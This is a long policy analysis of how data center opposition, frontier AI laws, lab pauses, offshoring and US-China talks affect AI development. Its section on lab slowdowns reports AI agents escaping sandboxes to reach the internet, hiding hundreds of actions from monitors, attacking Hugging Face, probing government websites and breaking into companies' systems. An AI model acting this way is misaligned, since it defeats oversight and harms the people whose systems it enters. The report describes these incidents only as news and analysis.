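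Even the lower estimate suggests that towns could ask for more than they usually get. At $543 million a year, each day of delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt data center about $1.5 million. At that rate, the $14 million that Saline Township, Michigan, got in its settlement equals less than ten days of delay. But a town can demand a high price only if it can actually delay the project and the developer has no equally good site elsewhere.

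Utility regulators have more power to impose such costs. On July 31, Virginia's State Corporation Commission ordered Dominion Energy to develop a system that makes large new customers contribute to the cost of substations and lines built specifically for them. This raises c in the formula for every project that needs such infrastructure, and a developer can't avoid the increase by moving to another town that Dominion serves.

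### How lenders and investors treat local consent

Delay costs more for a developer that has borrowed money. One that owes $1 billion at 8% interest pays $80 million a year while its site earns nothing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues leave this cost out of their model because they assume that the company pays from its own cash. They warn that long delays can also force lenders and developers to renegotiate a deal, or cause it to collapse.

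Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that political backlash must now be "underwritten like land, power, or labor", meaning that investors should assess and price local opposition before they commit money, as they would a missing grid connection. The analysts separated complaints that a better design can address, such as water use, from "societal objections" that it can't. They said early signs of trouble tend to appear in a town's meeting agenda or a local Facebook group well before anyone sues. This is advice from a bank's researchers, so it's weaker evidence of lenders' behavior than a refused loan or a higher interest rate would be.

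Many investors seemed less concerned. Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* (2026) reported in August that data center businesses were still rising in value, and that investors often thought better community education would solve the problem. JLL found that companies usually begin consulting residents 6 to 18 months after making the main decisions, when residents can change very little, which suggests that companies could at least start sooner.

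Project Jupiter may show who pays when a permit fails. Oracle, which had agreed to be a major tenant, sent its notice about events outside its control to the investment firm Blue Owl. Chief Investment Officer reports that Oracle hopes to defer payments if the data center opens late or never, but it's unclear whether the notice will succeed. If it does, Blue Owl will have to wait for its money, and other financiers will have good reason to demand that tenants pay whatever happens to the permit.

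Lenders who finance a site before it has its permits take on more of the political risk than those who finance the equipment, because a company can install chips in another building if the first one is late, but it can't move land or foundations. Doug Colandrea of Kroll Bond Rating Agency told the magazine that chips are currently the biggest part of the financing he sees, and that companies keep much of this financing off their balance sheets.

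Large companies can also spread the risk over many sites. Oracle's executives told investors in September that they don't assume every project will arrive on time and that they have backup options. If a company needs one of five sites and each has a 20% chance of being refused, the chance of losing all five is about 1 in 3,000. A developer with only one site has a 1 in 5 chance of losing everything it has spent there. The large company's risk is higher if one decision, such as a governor's order, can stop several sites at once.

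## Whether opposition reaches the training and release of frontier models

A laboratory that loses a planned data center can keep training models on the chips it already uses, but it can't do as much at once. How much local opposition slows frontier AI therefore depends on what a laboratory gives up when it has less compute than it wanted.

### How laboratories divide scarce compute

A laboratory needs compute for inference, for the final training run of each model, and for many smaller experiments to find out which methods work. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to inference. The final training runs for the models it released were a small part of the $5 billion. Inference has probably taken a larger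 share since then because sales have grown so much.

Suppose a company planned to have 100,000 chips, with 40,000 serving customers, 45,000 running experiments and 15,000 on a three-month final training run. A delayed data center leaves it 10,000 chips short. If it takes them all from customers, it loses up to a quarter of its sales until the data center opens. If it takes them all from the final run, the run lasts nine months, and the company has to sell an old model against its rivals' new ones for the extra six. Cutting experiments doesn't reduce sales this quarter but weakens later models. A company that thinks leading is valuable would protect the final run and cut something else.

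The available evidence mostly fits this. In February 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-4.5 because it had run out of chips. That August he told reporters that OpenAI had better models it couldn't offer because it lacked the capacity. The same month, Anthropic began limiting how much its heaviest users could use its coding tool each week. In March 2026 OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for other work. Each of these decisions limited what customers could use. But these are the companies' own explanations, and blaming a chip shortage looks better than admitting that a product was losing money. The explanations also don't include how many experiments the companies canceled at the same time.

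The order could change, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have more reason to protect revenue than they had in 2025. Anthropic now has to report its sales to shareholders every quarter, and OpenAI has had trouble raising money.

The total effect also looks small so far. New York's pause and the local moratoria together delay a little over 2 gigawatts, about 3% of the demand that Goldman Sachs forecasts for US data centers in 2027. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, a laboratory with 3% less compute would be about ten days behind, and a laboratory with half the compute would be more than seven months behind. Both estimates are too low because researchers also need compute to find better methods. The ten-day estimate is also low because the 2 gigawatts exclude projects that officials refused individually. Still,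 to delay frontier models by more than a few weeks, opponents would need to block far more capacity than they have so far.

### Whom a shortage favors

A shortage raises the price of renting chips, which hurts small customers most. If the rental price rises from $2 to $3 an hour per chip, a start-up with $20 million that rents 1,000 chips around the clock runs out of money after about nine months instead of fourteen. Google owns its data centers and designs many of its own chips, so it can keep its researchers supplied. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their capacity, but under long contracts that a start-up couldn't sign.

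This would be an awkward result for opponents who dislike concentrated power, but it isn't certain. The largest companies have the most construction planned and therefore the most to lose, and a small laboratory that builds on open-weight models needs much less compute. The evidence is mostly bank forecasts, such as Aliaga's.

### What the laws on frontier developers require

Legislators can also regulate the models directly. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google objected. Anthropic asked for changes and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

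Scott Wiener, the bill's author, returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits before the bill passed.

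New York's RAISE Act was weakened more. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Opponents included the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them.

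| Law | Who has the main duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained on more than 10^25 operations, at any revenue | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |

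The thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. 100,000 chips each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about a month to reach 10^26, so the American laws cover only the largest training runs.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same approach but adds the outside audits that California dropped. An audit can show that a company is ignoring its own safety plan, but it doesn't give the auditor power to stop a training run. OpenAI had earlier backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. That bill would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and hadn't acted recklessly.

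The EU imposes heavier duties on developers of the most capable models, who have to test them, reduce any serious risks to society, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models in late 2023, partly to protect their own start-ups, and the final law kept the strictest duties for the top tier. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine one that refuses. None of the American laws gives a regulator that power. But the Commission's power covers sales in Europe, so a company could still train the model in Texas, use it for its own research and sell it outside Europe.

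The fines differ just as much. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in about eight minutes. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion.

California's law does constrain training in one indirect way. Because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes, a promise in that framework to stop at a certain danger level becomes a legal duty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards it had promised. OpenAI disputed that reading of the promise. A company can also avoid the duty by promising less. It must publish and justify any major change to its framework, but it doesn't need the state's permission. OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging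 Face* (2026).

### The White House Accord

President Trump mocked fears about AI safety for most of 2026, but on September 29 he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorized hacking, both during training and after release. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check those controls, and an independent board committee would receive the reports.

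The Accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The Accord's text, quoted in full in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

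Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the force's members met the companies on December 3 and announced a schedule. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

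These dates give outsiders something to check. But the Accord has no procedure for stopping a dangerous model. An auditor who finds one reports it to a committee of the company's board, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem and can decide whether training continues in the meantime. Two weeks before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so signing required the most of companies that hadn't.

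### Federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as an official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

The commission has no power to license models, but it can demand internal documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a company announces safety controls and doesn't use them, the announcement could be deceptive. This gives voluntary promises, possibly including the Accord, some legal weight. The commission has also made companies delete AI models. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to destroy face recognition programs built from users' pictures without proper consent. Those were small programs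 from a small company, and the problem was how it had used the data. A similar order against a frontier model would be a much bigger step, and the companies would fight it in court.

Senator Hawley's investigation of OpenAI mainly affects what executives write down. An engineer's warning about a training run becomes harder to ignore if a senator may read it aloud a year later. Democratic committee chairs could keep up that pressure after January.

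### What the laboratories slowed down

Laboratories slowed their own work several times in the second half of 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and is adjusted to favor the behavior that scored well. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns patterns from a huge collection of data.

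| Company | What it slowed | When | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks in the summer | Pause over |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Resumed |
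| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 released instead |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | Still delayed |

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the August pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerous enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. Right after discovering the attack, OpenAI had stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then isolated the work better and set other AI programs to watch for suspicious behavior.

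The monitoring required by OpenAI's own safety rule uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it covers. With a fixed number of chips, OpenAI would therefore get about 17% less of that work done. That reduction is several times the 3% of capacity that New York and the local moratoria have delayed, though it applies only to the monitored work.

OpenAI's September pause in training began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training after 11 days.

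OpenAI announced the restart only on October 23, three weeks later. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The pause led to repairs, but it is less clear whether it made the training safe. OpenAI alone decided that the pause could end.

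According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on November 17 (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026), so customers got a new flagship between two and seven weeks later than planned.

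Anthropic's delay is the only one that affects pretraining. Amodei announced on November 30 that it would last at least six weeks. The company is using the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs continue, which partly offsets the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also held back general release of some new advanced models.

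A six-week delay matters less than it would have a year earlier. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, the company would match a year of its earlier progress in about 26 weeks, or about 32 if all work stopped for six weeks.

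### Why they slowed down

Safety incidents best explain OpenAI's training pauses. The company started restricting its agents as soon as it learned of the July attack, weeks before Hawley demanded documents, and stopped training in September after another agent escaped. During the pauses, it worked on the failures behind those incidents. It also published a list of ways its agents had escaped, which it would hardly have needed to do if safety were just an excuse.

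OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Its framework had already committed it to pause development if a model reached the Critical level, as Astra then appeared to do (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). So a promise made before the attack was part of the reason it acted. California's law may have made that promise harder to break, though OpenAI didn't mention the law in its August statement.

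Legal risk probably mattered more to OpenAI after the first incident than before it. Breaking into another company's computers is illegal, and although a court could treat a first escape as an accident, a second would look reckless if OpenAI had changed nothing in between. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stop in September that didn't depend on any new AI law. Politics may also have played a part. The Associated Press tied the September pause to the disclosure, hours earlier, that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's report gives a more specific account, tying the pause to the escape on September 20, but both could have influenced the decision.

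The more cynical of two commercial explanations is that companies can cite safety to hide a failed training run or a business in trouble. OpenAI announced its first pause while investors were complaining about slow growth. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the company's revenue had risen 18% from the first quarter to the second, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. The article also quotes online commenters who suspected that safety was an excuse. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it was, but nobody has produced evidence that the paused runs were failing.

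The other form is more convincing. Companies want to buy a model that stays within its instructions, and an agent that goes beyond them to access other people's systems is both defective and dangerous. OpenAI could have had good business reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 even if nobody had been campaigning about AI safety. Anthropic also has a business reason to guard the weights of its next model, because a thief who copied them would take an asset worth billions.

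Anthropic's delay is the hardest to explain. Amodei says it wasn't due to any incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred, and that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is finished. It also reports that the share-sale filing of October 26 listed the delay among its risk factors, a month before Amodei presented it as an act of leadership.

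The delay is probably real, because a false statement to investors in the filing could bring lawsuits. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that the decision could cost it money. Its existing business suffered little. It launched updated Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

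Anthropic's behavior earlier in the year suggests that politics influenced it, though not protest. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would now consider pausing only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while rivals raced ahead. Anthropic also cited a political climate that had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth. Nine months later, with an incoming Congress more willing to regulate, the company delayed a model on its own and asked for a law that would make its rivals wait too. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

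The effect of the political change on the company can't be separated from the effects of other events between February and November. During that period, the Hugging Face attack occurred, Anthropic's models broke into three organizations' systems during tests, and the models became much more capable.

None of the companies mentions opposition to data centers in its explanation. If that opposition contributed, it did so indirectly, by helping to elect politicians who might regulate training. AI safety campaigners are more likely to have had influence, because the companies now repeat their argument and more than a thousand of the companies' employees signed the July letter on pacing. But no laboratory stopped a major training run for safety reasons until agents had broken into real companies.

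The next restriction may be on release. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that some new models might never reach the public, and that their companies were discussing whether to keep future models internal or stop training more advanced ones. Only stopping training would satisfy safety campaigners, because a company could still use an unreleased model to help build the next one, and outsiders would know less about it.

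## Whether building moves to other countries

Two North Carolina legislators warned that a data center their state refused might go to Virginia or overseas. A project that moves to another county or state still adds to American computing power, and one that moves to Finland or the United Arab Emirates will often still serve an American company. Opposition shifts work to China only if Chinese companies build or sell more because American ones build less.

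### Moving within the United States

The evidence is best for moves within the United States. The developer Tract, for example, quickly returned to the Phoenix area with a new proposal. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say American projects proceed quickly because developers can avoid hostile places and choose friendly states, often building far from large cities. Fortune (2026) reports that projects have spread from Northern Virginia and Northern California to rural communities.

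That spread doesn't show how many developers left because of opposition, since they also needed land and power. Data Center Watch's totals don't show this either, because a project stays in the blocked total even if the developer moves it nearby.

Moving gets harder as restrictions spread from counties to states. A developer can avoid a county's moratorium by building in another county, but Governor Abbott's permit freeze covered all of Texas. Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have welcomed data centers, but legislators there have also proposed bills to block new ones.

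### What keeps the work in the United States

About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of a data center's capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so cheaper land and labor abroad save little. The United States also has the largest stock market and the companies that pay for most of the construction. The country's AI researchers are a weaker reason to build there, because they can use a distant cluster over a network.

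Revenue affects a data center's value more than any of these costs. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to that value. Some customers want computing nearby, and many countries require companies to process certain data within their borders. Hyperscalers would therefore build abroad even if no American town opposed them.

The main attraction of building abroad is speed. The model ranks the United States second of ten countries, behind the UAE, but a year's delay would also put it behind Finland, Canada and India. Subsidies can matter too. India offers data center operators a 20-year tax holiday that could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as a year's delay costs. Cheap electricity matters less because power usually costs an AI data center less than a tenth of its revenue.

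Local opposition would therefore have to delay typical American projects by many months before building abroad looked attractive. Even then the gain would be modest, since the UAE's advantage in the model is only about 3.5% of a data center's value.

### Moving to an ally or the Gulf

Gulf governments can override residents and direct state-owned utilities to serve data centers first. But in March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war could push the UAE from first place to sixth.

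The region's power supply is also limited. Gulf countries generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States. Ten one-gigawatt campuses running all year would use about 88 terawatt-hours, more than a tenth of the Gulf's total.

Clear cases of American projects moving abroad because of local opposition are hard to find. OpenAI announced its large UAE campus in May 2025, when American councils were still passing very few moratoria. The best evidence of moves across borders comes from Europe, where some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of long waits for power on Germany's congested grid. This suggests that long political delays could also drive developers abroad.

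An American company that builds in the Gulf is still subject to American law. A county can refuse land only within its borders, but Congress can regulate what an American company trains anywhere, so safety campaigners could still get limits on OpenAI's training in the UAE. The moratorium bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go further by banning chip exports.

The Trump administration has kept foreign sites open to American companies while trying to close them to Chinese ones. In November 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly. An American hyperscaler that loses a site in Ohio can therefore still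 build in Malaysia.

### Opposition in Europe and South Korea

Many countries that might take American projects face opposition of their own. *Public perception and data centre delays*, a study by the consultancy STL Partners, estimates that public concerns have affected $41.85 billion of data center investment in Europe and $76.75 billion in the United States. The European figure covers ten countries and includes projects that developers delayed, canceled or redesigned, according to Computer Weekly.

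The American figure is less than half of what Data Center Watch reported for 2025 alone, so the two firms must count differently. The affected investment in Europe was more than half as large as in the United States, which is surprising because the European Union had less than 5% of the world's advanced AI computing power in 2025, about a fifteenth of the American share. Part of the explanation may be that STL Partners also counts ordinary data centers.

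The objections are similar to those in Ohio. In the firm's 50 case studies, water use and the loss of rural land each made up 22% of the concerns, and strain on the grid made up 21%. In the German town of Groß-Gerau, near Frankfurt, the council voted 18 to 14 to reject a €2.5 billion campus, according to Grabien News. The developer, Vantage, has abandoned its project in Aurora, Colorado.

European governments have often restricted new data centers because electricity is scarce. Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and the country's grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, possibly until 2028. In December 2025, however, the Irish energy regulator adopted a policy that lets new data centers connect if they bring their own generators or batteries. Campaigners in Scotland called Ireland a "cautionary tale" in a CNBC report, and the Scottish government paused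 planning approvals for new hyperscale data centers. Denmark passed an emergency law that could send data centers to the back of the queue for grid power.

The same report cites the European Data Center Monitor, which found that officials rejected or restricted more than 70 projects between January and April 2026, more than in all of 2025. But national governments can overrule local ones. A council near London refused a data center campus at Abbots Langley in 2024, and the British government later approved it.

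In June 2026 South Korea's government named AI data centers as one of three major investment projects, but in July officials announced plans to require consent from most residents living within 200 meters of a proposed site. The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* reports that residents of Seoul's Geumcheon district had by then been protesting for months to get a building permit revoked. The consent rule would give neighbors more power than most Americans have, but a developer could avoid it by choosing a site with few homes nearby.

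The European Commission still wants to triple the bloc's data center capacity within seven years, according to E&E News' *The EU wants to build thousands more data centers*. Much of that capacity would serve the same American companies. SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* cites a McKinsey projection that big technology firms will account for 65% of European demand by 2028.

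### What limits China

Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the Chinese system can override local opposition and speed up permits, but they give no examples involving data centers. Earlier disputes suggest officials sometimes yield. After thousands of people marched against a chemical plant in Xiamen in 2007, the government moved it to neighboring Zhangzhou. In 2013 officials in Guangdong canceled a uranium processing plant within days of street protests.

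Chinese residents can sometimes win a local dispute, but they can't vote out officials or build a national movement. Since 2022 the government has also avoided some conflicts by encouraging companies to put data centers in western regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, where land and power are cheaper. It restricts AI for its own reasons too, and since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public.

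A shortage of chips limits China's AI industry much more than opposition from residents does. China had about 14% of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that its output of AI chips that year was only 1–4% of American output. In the same year, it generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. It has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

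An American county that refuses a data center does not relieve that shortage. The chips meant for the site will probably go to another data center in the US or an allied country, because US rules keep the most advanced chips out of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip Chinese companies could buy was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, and that they had ordered few of them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

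Chinese companies could also rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia. The November rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than a limit equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far too few to train a frontier model. The curbs may also speed up China's own chip industry, as Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect.

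Opposition could still narrow the American lead without moving anything to China. In 2025 the United States had about 5.4 times as much of this computing power as China. If opponents had cut the American total by a tenth, the ratio would have been about 4.8. That loss would be real, but much smaller than Matt Garman of Amazon implies when he warns of a "losing ticket". It would matter more if China learned to make enough good chips, since China could then use its advantage in electricity.

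Chinese companies might also gain customers. If a shortage of data centers made American models expensive, a business could download a free Chinese one and run it on rented chips. Beijing is already courting other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). This is the most plausible way American opposition could soon help a rival, but local moratoria have delayed too little data center capacity to have made much difference so far.

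### When a country gains from a pause

The China argument is stronger against a national halt to frontier AI. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that two rival countries could each pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest.

In their model, each country chooses either to race or to pause. It gets 1 if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets less, and if the winner loses control of its AI, both countries suffer a catastrophe. The model uses five variables:

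- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leading country is ahead.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that it gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, compared with the benefit of a safe win. C = 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is high, a lead in capability says less about who will win.
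- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

If its rival pauses, a country does at least as well by pausing when:

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))q / (1 − s) − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice, and B = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing improves a country's chances. The right-hand side is larger when winning matters more or when the rival is likely to win, so a country must then fear catastrophe more in order to pause.

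Suppose the countries are level, so that q is 0.5, and the loser gets nothing. With σ at 0.1, a country that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The table shows what it can expect from each choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rival pauses: pause / race | Rival races: pause / race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.06 / 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.45 | −0.06 / 0.13 |
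| 10 | 0.50 / −0.53 | −1.04 / −1.08 |

When C is below about 1.6, racing is better whatever the rival does. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, a country should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, it should pause even if its rival races.

The prisoner's dilemma that safety campaigners describe therefore applies only when C is below 1.6. Above that, a promise to pause can hold as long as each government believes the other. A lead makes agreement harder because the country behind gives up more by not racing. If one country has a 73% chance of winning, it would join a mutual pause at a C of only 0.4, but the country behind would join only if C were about 2.8 or higher.

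These results depend heavily on the model's definition of a pause. In the model, two countries that pause still develop superintelligence eventually, with no risk, and one of them wins, which is a very optimistic picture of a moratorium. If a pause instead meant that nobody ever built superintelligence, and each country valued that no more than losing safely, C would have to reach about 5.7 before a mutual pause held.

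The 15% risk from racing is another big assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of researchers. At 5%, the threshold for a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model has only two countries, which choose once and agree on the danger. It leaves out cheating, though a government that couldn't check whether its rival had paused might refuse to pause whatever the value of C.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C have risen since 2023. Their evidence includes open letters, polls, international summits and President Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and none of the polls measures what China's leaders think. Their paper also hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

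### How voters could change the calculation

The model treats each country as a single decision maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also wants to win the next election, which may matter more to it than the country's long-term interest. Domestic opposition could therefore give a government a reason not to race even if it doesn't fear a catastrophe.

Suppose American voters would punish their government for racing, and the government considers that punishment as bad as losing a tenth of the value of a safe win. With the table's numbers, the United States would then join a mutual pause if C reached about 0.8, instead of 1.6, and would pause alone if C reached about 5.2, instead of 8.9.

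But China's government faces no such election. If both governments put C at 1, the United States would now pause if China did, but China would still do better by racing. Knowing this, the United States would race too. In this model, pressure on one government can't produce a mutual pause unless the other government already wants one or has its own reasons to fear losing control. This also makes it less likely that a movement in American towns could by itself stop frontier AI worldwide.

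American opposition could still help when C is high enough for both countries to want a pause but neither trusts the other. China might find an American promise more believable if voters would punish a president for breaking it. But voters change their minds, and the next president could withdraw from the agreement, so a treaty approved by the Senate would be more reassuring.

China's leaders have their own reasons for caution, because an AI that escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party too. When Xi Jinping met Trump on November 19, he said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state outlet Global Times. He risked little by saying this, so it is weak evidence that he would accept limits on Chinese companies.

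### Talks between Washington and Beijing

South China Morning Post (2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to hold a formal dialogue on AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later, so neither the attack nor the campaigning that followed can explain the original decision.

The United States and China held a first round of talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Trump wrote that both he and China wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments nevertheless announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

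ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of their new dialogue. Beijing called it an AI dialogue. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but that is Trump's preferred name for all AI and doesn't mean the talks are about banning superintelligence. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). That could make both countries' models safer, but it wouldn't slow their development.

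Trump and Xi met again at the November 19 summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington announced its new chip rule. Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

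The incident channel is the most concrete result, though by the Shenzhen meeting the governments had agreed only in principle to explore it. Its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

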